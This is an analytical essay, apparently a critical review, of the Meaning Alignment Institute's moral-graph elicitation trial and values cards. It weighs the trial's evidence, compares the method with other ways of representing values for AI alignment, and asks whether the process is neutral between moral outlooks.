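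The gain in respect is harder to interpret, because participants read one another's cards but not one another's opinions. A Democrat who sees a card about helping the girl find wise people to talk to may well think better of the person it came from without learning that he would ban abortion. The survey results don't show whether she would still respect him if she knew.

### The comparison with Pol.is

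For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two studies on Pol.is, each with 300 people drawn from equivalent samples. One repeated Anthropic's exercise in gathering rules for a chatbot, starting with 25 of the statements Anthropic had used. The other asked what ChatGPT should consider when answering the Christian girl, starting with 25 chat responses from the main trial. Moral-graph elicitation scored higher than Pol.is on every relevant survey question.

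The abortion study is the fairer comparison, since both groups considered the same question. But their experiences were very different: one group had a patient interviewer who thanked them for their thoughtfulness, and then read tidy cards written by a language model, while the other voted on statements that strangers had typed. If GPT-4 had rewritten each opinion as courteously as it writes a card, and added the person's reasons, respect might have risen just as much without any theory of what a value is. The comparison is good evidence that people prefer the whole process to Pol.is, but it can't show how much the theory contributed.

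It also compares how satisfied people were, whereas the theory's claim is about how much they agree. The institute illustrates that claim with the World Values Survey, in which 60,000 people around the world answer questions such as whether we depend too much on science and not enough on faith, and they disagree. The institute suspects they might agree much more if asked what ways of living are made possible by faith and science. To test this, researchers could ask the same people for both their opinions and their cards, then have everyone rate a sample of each. The trial came close to collecting this material, because every participant started with an opinion and nearly all ended with a card.

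### Four ways of avoiding conflict

Klingefjord and colleagues attribute the graph's coherence, even on a subject like abortion, to setting slogans aside, separating contexts, looking for a balancing value, and making no recommendation when they can't find such a value.

Suppose two brothers inherit their mother's house. One wants to sell it and the other wants to keep it. A mediator tells them that these are positions, and asks why they hold them. One brother cares about being able to look after his children, and the other about having a place where the family can gather. The mediator says that these concerns belong to different parts of life, suggests that both brothers really care about family, and leaves out of her report the one point on which they still disagree. The brothers endorse the whole report. They may also get on better afterwards, which has some value, but they still have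 to decide whether to sell the house.

The rule about slogans comes from the definition of a value, so the graph could not have shown a conflict over whether abortion is murder, however divided the participants were. The criteria the chatbot finds in place of slogans are partly an empirical matter, since they could have been as opposed as the slogans were. But the institute says in its October report that it usually finds a "relatable, more universal value that many would agree with". That may be a discovery about people or a result of what the chatbot was looking for.

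Contexts work in much the same way. A parent can sensibly be firm with a toddler near a road and easygoing about a teenager's music, so some disagreements do come from people picturing different situations. But the language model writes the contexts, and two cards compete only if it puts them in the same one. Participants see the context when they vote on a story, so they have some chance to object.

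The search for a balancing value comes closest to testing the theory, because participants could have refused the values they were offered. They mostly accepted them. This supports the view that people can recognize a value they didn't start with as an improvement, although they were reading stories that GPT-4 had written to make the change look like an improvement.

The graph leaves out disputes by rule, so it will naturally look harmonious. But the amount left out, 4%, is an empirical finding. The definition of a value would have allowed one card to list "whether she is honoring her parents' wishes" and another "whether the decision is hers alone". If participants had divided over many such pairs, the designers would have had to leave out far more.

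The trial offers some evidence that a varied group of Americans will accept many of the same considerations for a chatbot to keep in mind. The institute wants to conclude something stronger, that disagreement about values is "at least partly" an illusion caused by ideological commitments. To support that, it would have to show that the excluded commitments weren't values, but the trial assumes this.

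The institute accepts that the modest claim also allows for disagreement about what the chatbot should say. But the chatbot has to give some answer, so a fuller test would show participants actual replies based on the winning cards and ask whether they still agreed.

### How many arrows did people dispute?

The October 2023 report measures conflict differently from the later paper, which gives a figure of 4%. Of 71 potential arrows with enough votes to consider, the institute dropped two (just under 3%) because people disagreed about which value was wiser.

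The two documents' figures can't be counts of the same thing, since a graph can't have 100 accepted arrows if there were only 71 candidates. The 2023 rule was also stricter than the 2024 paper's, which requires only a majority. A story that split voters between "wiser", "unrelated" and "unsure" would fail the 2023 rule because the answers were too scattered, but it would not be counted among the two contested cases. The institute doesn't say how many arrows it excluded for this reason.

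Each arrow was based on few votes. Five hundred people who each judged three stories could cast at most 1,500 votes, an average of 15 for each of the 100 arrows. The average would be lower if any votes went to stories that produced no arrow. If the public were evenly divided over a story, 15 randomly chosen voters would produce a majority for the arrow about half the time. The stricter 2023 rule offers some protection against this, but the simple majority rule offers very little.

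Most pairs of cards never became arrows. Eighty-five cards can form 3,570 pairs. Many of those combine cards from different scenarios and may not need comparing, but if we divide the cards evenly among the three scenarios, there are still more than 1,100 pairs within scenarios. Arrows join fewer than one in ten of those. Because GPT-4 looked for related cards to put to a vote, it probably passed over the pairs with least in common. We therefore can't infer from the low rates of conflict among the pairs it selected how much conflict the others would have produced.

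The single cycle is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 also chose the direction of each story. If it had always moved people from firmness towards understanding, participants who could only accept or reject its stories could never have produced a cycle, since removing arrows from a graph without cycles doesn't create one. The cycle that did appear shows that GPT-4 wasn't perfectly consistent. Voters in the 2023 report could also call a change a loss of wisdom, so they had some means of objecting to a direction. Even so, part of the graph's coherence comes from GPT-4's consistency in proposing directions.

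The institute's evidence that the two parties came together is even weaker. It reports many cases in which Republicans and Democrats voted for different values but agreed that a third was wiser than either. According to a footnote, it confirmed this by searching the data for instances where a Republican and a Democrat had voted for different values and both had judged the same third value wiser than their own. As described, one Republican and one Democrat are enough for an instance. Among hundreds of participants, you would probably find such pairs even if the parties were badly divided. Comparing the share of Republicans who accepted each arrow with the share of Democrats who did would be more informative.

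### What did 89% agree to?

Another figure, 89%, is supposed to show that people accept the result even when their own value doesn't win. The designers have described this figure in several ways. According to the main text of the 2024 paper, they showed participants their own card and two neighbors from the finished graph, one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise. They asked whether the participant's card had ended up in a fair position, and 89% agreed.

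The abstract turns this into 89% who thought the final graph was fair. An appendix goes further and claims that, in 89% of cases, people who had articulated a less wise value endorsed the winning value over their own. It refers back to the question about a fair position. *Full-Stack Alignment* reports the figure as the share who agreed that "both the process and the output were fair".

These are different claims. If your photograph comes fourth in a competition, you might call that fair because the top three were better, or you might still prefer your own but call it fair because the judges looked carefully and counted honestly. You endorse the winner only in the first case. The appendix also describes a different group of people, since somebody whose card came top has no wiser card to endorse. And the card just above yours isn't necessarily the winner. Unless the designers asked further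 questions and happened to get the same percentage each time, only the claim about a fair position matches the question they describe.

The difference matters because Klingefjord and colleagues build on the stronger version. They suggest that a superintelligent system could one day add arrows to the graph and that people could check them, partly because participants "retroactively endorsed" values that others had judged wiser than their own. The institute was more cautious in its October 2023 report, saying the idea would work only if the system couldn't invent good-sounding moral reasoning for any change at all, and if a series of sound steps didn't lead to a bizarre graph.

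### Cards from other scenarios

The designers also tested whether a card elicited for one situation would be useful in another. They showed participants a mix of cards from all three scenarios and asked which would be wise to apply in their own scenario. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues reason that if cards were tied to the situation they came from, participants would have chosen only those from their own scenario.

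The way the software picked the cards makes this result less surprising. It took the 12 most popular cards and the 12 newest, ranked them by similarity to the participant's own card, and showed the top six. Participants therefore saw a card from another scenario only if it resembled something they already cared about. They did turn down more than 60% of the cards they saw, so they weren't just approving everything. But a test of whether cards transfer should include some that shouldn't transfer, such as a card about sparking a child's enthusiasm when the question is about a frightened girl.

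A perfect score would be a problem for the designers, because they think values depend heavily on context. If it makes no difference which scenario a card comes from, the cards may be more general than they intended. People may have liked the cards because they were so general, just as people on Pol.is liked the statement that an AI should be fun.

Klingefjord and colleagues also include a conversation in which GPT-4 uses cards from the trial to advise a parent whose son won't take his Ritalin, a situation none of the participants had considered. The cards seem to shape the advice in sensible ways. But one of the paper's authors played the parent, so the conversation is a demonstration of how the graph could be used.

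### Did the process find the experts?

The value card "Informed Autonomy" is the designers' main evidence that the graph gets wiser as more people take part. They wanted to see whether the process would bring out the values of people with relevant expertise without anyone appointing experts beforehand. For the abortion question, they counted people as experts if they had unique relevant life experience, meaning that they had had an abortion or considered one. A language model found 60 conversations in which participants explicitly mentioned this experience. Those conversations produced 20 different values, and "Informed Autonomy" was the most common, at 22%, or about 13 people. As the designers added votes from more participants, the card rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

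The result fits the idea that a chain of judgments can bring out a value that a simple vote would miss. But nearly four in five of these experts had articulated some other value. One of them was probably the woman whose losing card was "Religious Adherence", who told the chatbot that she would have had an abortion in college. The designers also don't say how common "Informed Autonomy" was among people who had never considered an abortion. If it was just as popular with them, we learn nothing in particular about expertise from its rise.

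The choice of experts is open to moral dispute. Someone who thinks the central question is what a fetus is owed might look to philosophers, doctors or priests, while others might ask women who regretted their decision. Klingefjord and colleagues chose a reasonable definition, which they call a proxy, but the card's rise counts as a gain in wisdom only if you already think the most common value in this group is wise. According to the abstract, the process "often" brings expert values to the top, but the paper's evidence is the path of this one card. A better test would be to name the experts and their values in advance for several questions, perhaps experienced teachers for the boy who won't do his homework, and then see which cards rose.

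### What happened to the larger graph?

The institute never presented the trial as conclusive. The trial covered three questions in one country, and Klingefjord and colleagues note that the process might work less well in places such as Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates. Nobody had used a model trained on the graph, and the institute expected satisfaction to fall once a graph had consequences that some people disliked.

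In October 2023 the institute planned to gather values from around the world on 100 cases, at a cost of about $50,000 for participants and computing, and then fine-tune a version of ChatGPT on the result. Users would report cases the model handled badly and say which values they wished it had used, and the institute would update the graph. In the 2024 paper, the designers wrote that they were already training a model on a new, larger graph and would soon know whether people preferred it.

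The larger graph seems to have become a synthetic one, meaning that a language model generates the material. The Meaning Alignment Institute's list of projects includes a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" for training an open model. Klingefjord's request for funds had also promised synthetic data, along with a dataset and an academic paper. In his final report to the donors, he says only that the money had come from other sources and directs them to the institute's blog.

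In 2024 the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a small open model based on Meta's Llama 3.1 that developers can download. To make its training data, the institute collected and generated harmful, heavy and exploratory questions, used a language model to work out what was worth attending to in each situation, and generated answers based on those considerations. The model marks which consideration inspired each part of a reply. The institute warns that the model's understanding of values is based on synthetic data and may not match real-world ethics. No paper accompanies the model. In a small study, 78 crowd workers found its answers more interesting and novel, but the institute did not consider this conclusive.

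This model tests whether attentional policies work as a training format. It can't test the agreement found among the 500 Americans, because a language model chose the considerations and members of the public didn't judge which were wiser. It is as uncertain as it was in 2023 whether people would still call a graph fair after living with a model trained on it.

Judging by published work, other uses of the method didn't get far either. The institute listed a proposal for a moral graph about housing policy in San Francisco and talks with groups interested in peacebuilding, but it had no funding for them at the time. *Full-Stack Alignment* gives "few existing implementations" as a problem for the whole family of approaches that includes moral-graph elicitation, and leaves open whether the process can scale to larger and more diverse populations.

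The Meaning Alignment Institute has turned its attention to other work. Its recent blog posts are about economic institutions after advanced AI, a social app, and the character of AI models, and none of their titles mentions a second graph made by the public. *Model Integrity and Character* (2026) praises the 84-page constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude because it describes a character, whereas OpenAI's equivalent lists rules. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the institute still describes moral-graph elicitation as a way to crowdsource moral wisdom and fine-tune models.

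As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication. The institute released data on the trial's participants and their contributions, so other researchers could at least check how many votes each arrow received and whether Republicans and Democrats accepted the same ones.

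## What would other theories of value have collected from the same people?

Helen is an invented participant. She believes that abortion is wrong because it kills a child, and she trusts her church's teaching on it. Years ago a pregnant friend came to her in a panic. Helen sat up with her all night, phoned an older woman from the church and mostly listened. The friend had an abortion anyway. Helen drove her home from the clinic, though she still thinks the abortion was wrong.

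Suppose six teams of researchers each ask Helen how ChatGPT should answer the Christian girl from the trial. The teams disagree about what a value is, so they write down different things. (The entries are as invented as Helen is.)

| Method | What the team might write down |
|---|---|
| Values card | "Steady Company": signs that she is facing this alone; people she trusts who have lived longer; moments when fear is rushing her; ways to connect the choice with her faith |
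| Preference comparison | Prefers the reply that advises against abortion to the reply that lists her options |
| Statement and votes | "The AI should tell people that abortion is wrong", with the numbers for and against |
| Schwartz's basic values | High on benevolence and tradition, low on power and hedonism |
| Claims | The girl may ask for honesty and help; the unborn child may ask not to be killed |
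| Contractualism | Rejects any principle that lets a chatbot present abortion as one option among several, because of what happens to the child |

Helen's card is realistic. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes people who first wanted a reply like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and ended up attending to things like chances to consult trusted mentors. Her card records most of what she did for her friend but leaves out her belief that abortion is wrong.

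*Full-Stack Alignment* sorts ways of representing values into three families. "Preferentist" models rank options without recording why anyone ranks them that way. "Values-as-text" covers slogans, mission statements and constitutions for AI models, which people write in ordinary sentences without defining what makes a sentence a value. "Thick" models restrict what can count as a value or a norm. Values cards belong to the thick family, and this classification also puts contractualist models there. Schwartz's scores fit awkwardly because they come with a theory of values but reduce each value to a number.

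### Choosing between two replies

A team that collects comparisons assumes that Helen's values are whatever ranking of outcomes best explains her choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the formula that researchers most often use to get from choices to a ranking:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that Helen makes choice c, E[U(c)] is how good she can expect the result to be by her own standards, and β is how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random. The method collects only her choices. If she would pick the reply against abortion nine times out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1, so β times the difference in expected utility is ln 9, or about 2.2.

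Unlike the card, that number does record which of two actual replies Helen judged better, all things considered. The card doesn't indicate what the girl should hear about abortion itself.

The comparison doesn't record Helen's reasons, and *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily an outsider can guess wrong. In its example, a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two replies politely ask what this means, and a rater prefers the longer one. She found the shorter one a little snarky because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English, but an outsider might think she liked the extra detail. Helen's choice could likewise reflect her view of abortion, or just a dislike of lists.

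Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, works out how those standards trade off in this case, and then decides. A values card records the standards, and a preference comparison records the decision. Neither records the middle stage, in which Helen has to weigh her friend's fear against what she believes about the child.

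### Putting statements to a vote

In the Collective Constitutional AI exercise (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a value is any rule for the AI's behavior that one participant can write in a sentence and others can endorse. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran the exercise with 1,002 American adults on a modified version of Polis. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organizers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything a constitution couldn't change, which left 275 statements.

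The organizers chose among these by "group-aware consensus". Software grouped voters with similar opinions and found two groups. A statement's score was the share of one group likely to agree with it multiplied by the same share of the other. If 80% of one group and 10% of the other agreed with Helen's statement, it would score 0.08. To get into the constitution, it would have needed about 0.72, or roughly 85% agreement in each group.

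So her statement would almost certainly fail, but the organizers published the data, so anyone could look up what she proposed and how many people opposed it. Her values card doesn't record that dispute. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found other conflicts among the proposals. One participant wanted the AI to accept people of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations, while another didn't want it trained on the principles of "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Moral-graph elicitation would probably have treated the second proposal as ideological and asked about the reasons behind it.

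According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the exercise involves a kind of majority rule. That is a little unfair, since a statement with bare majorities in both groups would score only about 0.25. But the scoring rule protects only the groups the software finds. If devout Christians were a tenth of one group, a statement could pass easily even if all of them voted against it.

The vote leaves out nearly everything Helen learned from her friend. Her statement about abortion doesn't help a model respond to a girl who has already decided, or who is too frightened to think. She could have submitted a second statement about staying with people who are afraid, and it might well have passed, but nobody in this process would have asked her for one.

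### Scoring broad goals

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as broad goals that guide people across many situations and that each person ranks in their own order. His best-known list, from "Universals in the Content and Structure of Values" (1992), has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. In one of his questionnaires, respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale.

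Some people give high answers to everything, so researchers usually subtract a person's average from each of their scores. If Helen averages 4.0 and scores 5.6 on benevolence, 5.4 on tradition and 2.0 on power, her adjusted scores are +1.6, +1.4 and −2.0. These scores show what takes priority in her life, which an unweighted list of things to attend to can't show. We could also compare her with people in other countries who have never thought about chatbots.

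But the scores don't cover abortion, and a churchgoer who supports abortion rights could have the same ones. They also don't show the difficulty Helen was in that night. Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible ones near each other. Benevolence and tradition are close together, so someone reading her profile would have no reason to think the two had ever conflicted for her.

Klingefjord and colleagues complain that moral psychologists often discuss broad motives, such as purity or rule-following, that are too vague for judging a model's behavior. Schwartz's scores are too vague for this as well, although he designed the questionnaire to explain differences between people and cultures, not to train models.

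### Asking what people may claim from one another

The last two methods begin with the people a chatbot's answer affects. Klingefjord and colleagues had found Iason Gabriel's definition of values too vague, but defining values was never his main interest. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argued that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, not to discover which moral principles are true. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop this into a theory of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that an AI system should follow principles that come out of a fair process and that its makers can justify to everyone it affects.

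This is an account of how to choose principles, so a team would have to invent the interview too. The team might ask Helen whom the reply to the girl will affect and what each of them is entitled to ask for. The list could be long, because *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts the interests of society and developers as well as those of users. Helen would add the unborn child. The team would then record her conviction as a claim on the child's behalf, which is how she understands it, whereas a card could only describe what she attends to.

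She wouldn't necessarily win. Many people deny that a fetus can have claims, and Gabriel and Keeling want principles that are justifiable in a society where people disagree about such things. The same dispute comes back if the team uses the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023) recommends for choosing principles for AI. Behind the veil, people choose without knowing what position they will have. Helen would have to imagine that she might be the girl, or an atheist. She and her opponents would disagree about whether she should also imagine that she might be the fetus, because they disagree about who counts.

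A list of claims would also mostly leave out Helen's generosity, which was the best thing about what she did. Her friend could perhaps have demanded honesty, but not that Helen stay up all night or drive her home. The card can record this sort of generosity because it isn't limited to what people owe each other.

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which he defends in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one somebody could reasonably reject. A team that followed him would ask Helen which principles she rejects and why. "God forbids it" wouldn't be enough, because her objection would have to concern what a principle does to particular people. "It allows someone to kill the child" would be enough if the child counts as one of those people. This method would also suit the woman who thinks a lie wrongs the person who hears it, because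 the team would ask for the kind of reason her card left out.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from a different idea of a contract. They look for the arrangement that people would agree to because it benefits all of them, and mention Scanlon's test in a footnote as an alternative. To measure mutual benefit, they multiply together what each party gains compared with not cooperating. Suppose the parties are Helen and a woman who supports abortion rights, and that without an agreement the chatbot will refuse to answer the girl at all:

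| The chatbot's policy | Helen's gain | The other woman's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that abortion is wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| List the clinics and legal deadlines | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Explain the options and help her find someone she trusts to talk to | 3 | 3 | 9 |

On these made-up numbers, the third policy wins. It is also close to what Helen's values card would recommend, but the table shows that she gave something up, gaining 3 when she wanted 5. In a moral graph, the same reply could look like something she had valued all along. However, the table doesn't determine who counts as a party, and a third column for the child could change the result.

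Levine and colleagues don't expect everyone to sit down and bargain, because that would take too long. An AI system could apply a rule from an earlier agreement, or it could simulate the negotiation using models of the people involved, in which case nobody would need to ask Helen anything. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) warns that simulations with current language models still fall short of the standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. It adds that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose ideas influenced some of this work, wanted the actual people to take part in the discussion.

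### The case for thick models, and for the other two

*Full-Stack Alignment* argues that preferences and plain text count too many things as values. If someone puts her career before her relationships, a preference model represents her the same way whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. A text may contain a slogan or a passing fashion. A thick model is meant to exclude these, to represent norms and shared goals as well as private wants, and to help a system apply a value in unforeseen situations. The paper compares it to a grammar, which rules out some strings of words without determining what anybody says.

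The complaint about unforeseen situations is the most persuasive. Suppose a model is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The instruction doesn't settle which it should do, but a card about helping a student work things out for herself would.

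Even if all this is right, it doesn't show that anyone should use values cards. Contractualist models are thick too, and Helen's claim about the child fits into them easily. The paper's comparison of formats also favors the cards from the start, because it contrasts a bare preference and a few slogans about the girl's abortion question with what people said after reflecting in an interview. But people who compare two replies can also reflect first, and people who write rules can add their reasons. Thick models are also, in the paper's own words, "still mostly theoretical".

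The best defense of collecting preferences is that they test what people will actually get. Helen may approve of every item on her card and be appalled by the reply a model produces from it. Comparing replies would reveal this at once, and she could do it without being good at describing her values or being told by a chatbot that her conviction isn't a value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize this approach, but they grant that utility functions are useful because they are compact, and that learning from ratings can work for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off everything they care about on one scale. Judging whether a reply is clear may be such a task, but advising the girl isn't.

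What they would put in place of preferences is also not a values card. They think an AI system should meet standards that suit its social role, and that the people concerned should negotiate those standards. This brings out something that both the card and the comparison can miss. Helen might believe that a friend should tell the girl abortion is wrong but that a company's chatbot has no business doing so. (Zhi-Xuan later became one of the main contributors to *Full-Stack Alignment*, so the two papers aren't independent criticisms of preferences.)

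Plain text has the advantage that people can read it and argue about it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public can debate a constitution much more easily than thousands of ratings by paid workers. Helen and her opponents all know what "The AI should tell people that abortion is wrong" means. But they could all approve "Steady Company" and still have very different ideas of what the AI would tell the girl.

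A language model has to interpret a values card, just as it has to interpret a written principle. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to evidence that in a substantial portion of preference-training data, the stated principles either conflict or don't favor either answer. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* adds that two models can read the same rules differently. With a values card, a model told to look for people the girl trusts still has to decide whether a boyfriend who wants her to have the abortion is one of them. The card's items are more specific than "be helpful", which makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it.

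*Full-Stack Alignment* exempts the law from its criticism of text, because courts have precedents and rules of interpretation. A defender of written constitutions could likewise add worked examples and a procedure for hard cases, which would supply much of the missing structure without requiring anyone to decide whether Helen's belief about abortion counts as a value.

Schuster and Kilov (2025) make a more general criticism in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*. They argue that crowdsourcing, preference training and constitutions all fail to justify a model's answers, or to make them politically legitimate, where people reasonably disagree about morality. Thick models aren't on their list, but a values card would escape the criticism only if it resolved the disagreement. Helen's view on abortion hasn't changed, so that disagreement remains.

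### Does the format change the result?

Bell and colleagues produced two constitutions of ten principles each. For the first, they gave a language model only people's choices between two replies, and it proposed principles that might explain them. For the second, the model drew half of the principles from the reasons people had written for their choices and half from general statements about how AI should behave.

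The researchers then showed both constitutions to 51 people. Forty-one preferred the second for their own use, and 43 considered it better grounded morally, compared with two for the first. Everyone who cited safety, ethics or fairness as a reason for their preference chose the second. Those who chose the first often wanted direct answers.

The difference also affected behavior. The researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each constitution and gave both copies 100 prompts designed to provoke bad answers. They coded the replies themselves and found harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of the first copy's replies and 11% of the second's. The two copies did about equally well on standard tests of knowledge and social bias.

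This suggests that what you ask people for affects the model you get, but it isn't a clean test of format. The general statements came from different people, who were answering a different question. When people explained a choice between two replies, they mentioned fairness less than 1% of the time, while 11.5% of the general statements did. That may be because people who are comparing two polite answers seldom have any unfairness to complain about. (The moral-graph designers' comparison with Pol.is used similar samples but measured only satisfaction.)

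If researchers assigned people to formats at random and asked them all about the same situation, differences between the people could no longer explain the result. In Helen's case, the comparison that matters is between the advice the girl would get from a model trained on Helen's card and the advice she would get from a model trained on Helen's statement.

Bell and colleagues also asked 50 other people to rate the principles one at a time, and the large preference for the second constitution disappeared. Ratings did not differ significantly on six of the seven criteria, and the first constitution's principles did slightly better on fairness. So people can like two sets of principles about equally when they see the principles one at a time, but strongly prefer one set when they see it whole. Participants in the moral-graph trial judged a handful of cards and a few pairs, so their approval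 of those cards is a poor guide to what they would think of all the winning cards together.

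## Is the process neutral between moral outlooks?

A participant who wants the Christian girl to make up her own mind about abortion can put almost exactly that on a values card, but a participant who thinks abortion kills a child can't put that belief on one. Yet *Full-Stack Alignment* says that AI systems can follow what people value "without imposing a particular vision of individual or collective flourishing". Political philosophers have argued for fifty years about what such a claim to neutrality could mean.

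They were arguing about states, which can tax and imprison people, not about moral-graph elicitation. But the institute wanted one model to serve people of every party and culture. *Full-Stack Alignment* suggests that moral graphs might guide AI agents that act as democratic representatives, for instance by negotiating limits on a building project on behalf of the millions of people it affects. Such an agent would owe people of different outlooks much the same fairness as a government does.

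### What neutrality could mean

Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), pictures a government that adopts a policy with certain intentions and expects it to have certain effects. Philosophers have looked for neutrality in both places, and they divide intentions into aims and reasons:

- Neutrality of aim: the government doesn't set out to make any particular idea of the good life more or less successful.
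- Neutrality of justification: its basic reason for the policy involves no judgment about the worth of any particular idea of the good life.
- Neutrality of effect: the policy doesn't leave one idea of the good life more successful than its rivals, or else the government makes up the difference.

Suppose a parliament makes the majority's church the official one, purely so that citizens will trust the government more. Its members have no opinion on whether the church's teachings are true. As Patten points out, their aim and their justification are both neutral, though they have plainly favored one religion. Requiring neutrality of effect would rule this out, but it would also rule out nearly everything else. Even basic liberties make it harder for a dull or unpopular way of life to keep its members, because they allow people to leave. Patten takes this argument partly from the philosopher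 Will Kymlicka.

He therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, which concerns how much the policy itself helps or hinders each group. Suppose a town opens its field to any team sport. The many softball players benefit at once, but the few cricketers still can't raise a team. The town has treated both groups alike, even though the effects are unequal.

### A grammar or a form to fill in

In its defense, *Full-Stack Alignment* compares a theory of value to a grammar and to a type system, the part of a programming language that checks what kind of data goes where and so prevents errors such as multiplying a surname by a date. A theory of this sort specifies how values are structured, how they relate and how they guide choices. It leaves people to decide which values to hold and whether, for example, to put fairness above efficiency.

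Comparing the process to grammar makes it seem more neutral than it is. People have stated every known creed in English, which allows both "abortion is wrong" and "abortion is not wrong", while a values card allows neither sentence. Type systems are a closer comparison because they reject some things people want to write. A strict one rejects some programs that would have run correctly, and programmers accept this because it also catches many mistakes.

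A rule about the form of values can be fair among all the people whose values fit it and still be unfair to everyone else. For example, Ireland had no national postcode system until 2015, so web forms that required a postcode were harder on the Irish than on the British, even though they didn't favor Cork over Galway.

A footnote in the paper likens its position to the distinction philosophers draw between metaethics and first-order ethics. Metaethics asks what moral claims and values are, for example whether "cruelty is wrong" states a fact or expresses an attitude. First-order ethics asks which acts are right and what is worth having. Two people can agree that cruelty is wrong and disagree about what kind of claim that is. The institute's definition of a value, as a criterion people hold to be part of living well, seems to belong to metaethics because it names no particular criterion.

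But the institute uses its definition to recommend values as well as describe them. It advises developers to train models on the values that meet the definition, and it leaves out the rest. This assumes that a model should take its guidance from what people find to be part of living well, even where they think they owe one another something else. That is a first-order moral claim that many moral philosophers would reject.

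The ranking raises the same difficulty. Klingefjord and colleagues compare values in pairs to avoid relying on an ultimate principle such as Kant's, but for a Kantian that principle is what distinguishes a moral improvement from a change of taste. They also consider it safer for each card to apply only in its own contexts, because then no value is likely to be "pushed too hard or universalized", whereas Kant tested a principle by asking whether you could will it as a universal law.

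### Five people answer the same question

In a hypothetical case, a woman tells ChatGPT that her mother has dementia and can no longer live alone. She asks whether to give up her job to look after her mother or move her into a care home. Five participants with different moral outlooks discuss this with the same interviewer and then vote on the same kinds of stories. Because the participants and their cards are invented, the example can test how the process is designed but not how it has worked in practice.

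| Participant | What the participant believes | What the card might list |
|---|---|---|
| Follower of role and ritual | A daughter serves her parents in the proper way | Gestures that show respect; occasions on which her mother should take the place of honor |
| Believer | God commands us to honor our parents | Ways to honor her mother as her faith asks; chances to pray about the decision |
| Kantian | She must never deceive her mother, even to calm her | Openings to tell her mother the truth; decisions her mother can still make |
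| Utilitarian | She should do whatever produces the most happiness in total | Signs of suffering in everyone affected; chances to do more good with the same time and money |
| Political egalitarian | The state should pay for care so that it doesn't fall on daughters | Signs that she feels obliged because she is a woman; relatives who could share the work |

People who follow role and ritual lose the least when their values are written as cards. In the *Analects*, Confucius complains that people call it filial to feed their parents, when they feed their dogs and horses too, and asks what the difference is without reverence. This is already close to a values card, because it tells a daughter what to attend to while she serves her mother dinner. But the card omits the source of the obligation. In this outlook, a daughter owes her mother reverence because she is her daughter, whether or not she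 finds it meaningful, and Edelman's early writings would treat that as an internalized expectation. *Full-Stack Alignment* accommodates this view better, observing that in some settings bowing simply is how people show respect, and that many people decide what to do by asking what suits their role.

Her card could win. GPT-4 might write a story about a man who visited his mother whenever he felt like it, until they set a fixed Sunday lunch and he learned what he had been missing. It might equally write one about a woman who stopped doing what daughters are supposed to do and began to follow her heart. As with discipline and curiosity, the result would depend on which story GPT-4 wrote and who voted.

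The believer's card records what the commandment is about but not that it is a commandment. In the trial, a card about adhering to one's religion lost to "Faith-anchored personal growth", so a religious card can come first, at least once it is about the believer's own relationship with her faith. A card about plain obedience might also win, since generations of readers of the *Confessions* have thought that Augustine became wiser when he gave up his ambitions and submitted to God. But a majority of voters, including those of other faiths and of none, would have to agree. Even then, the card would win because people judged it wise, whereas the believer thinks the commandment binds people whatever they judge.

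Much of what a Kantian wants would do well with voters. "Informed Autonomy" rose in the abortion ranking during the trial, and a Kantian could endorse much of what that title suggests. But a card can't make the ban on lying absolute, and it replaces the Kantian's reason for the ban with another. In the *Groundwork*, Kant imagines a man so overcome by grief that other people's troubles no longer move him, who helps them anyway because it is his duty. Kant thinks the man's help first has real moral worth at this point. If an interviewer asked the man what felt meaningful about helping, he would have very little to say.

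The utilitarian has a stranger problem, because she regards attention only as a means, not as part of living well. If daughters took better care of their mothers by never thinking about total happiness, she would advise them not to think about it. Henry Sidgwick accepted a similar conclusion about his own utilitarianism in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). A strict interviewer would have to conclude that her criteria aren't values. A lenient one would give her a card about compassion, which might win, but it wouldn't include an instruction to choose whatever produces the most total good. The card also couldn't win everywhere, because it competes in one context at a time, while she believes that her principle settles all of them.

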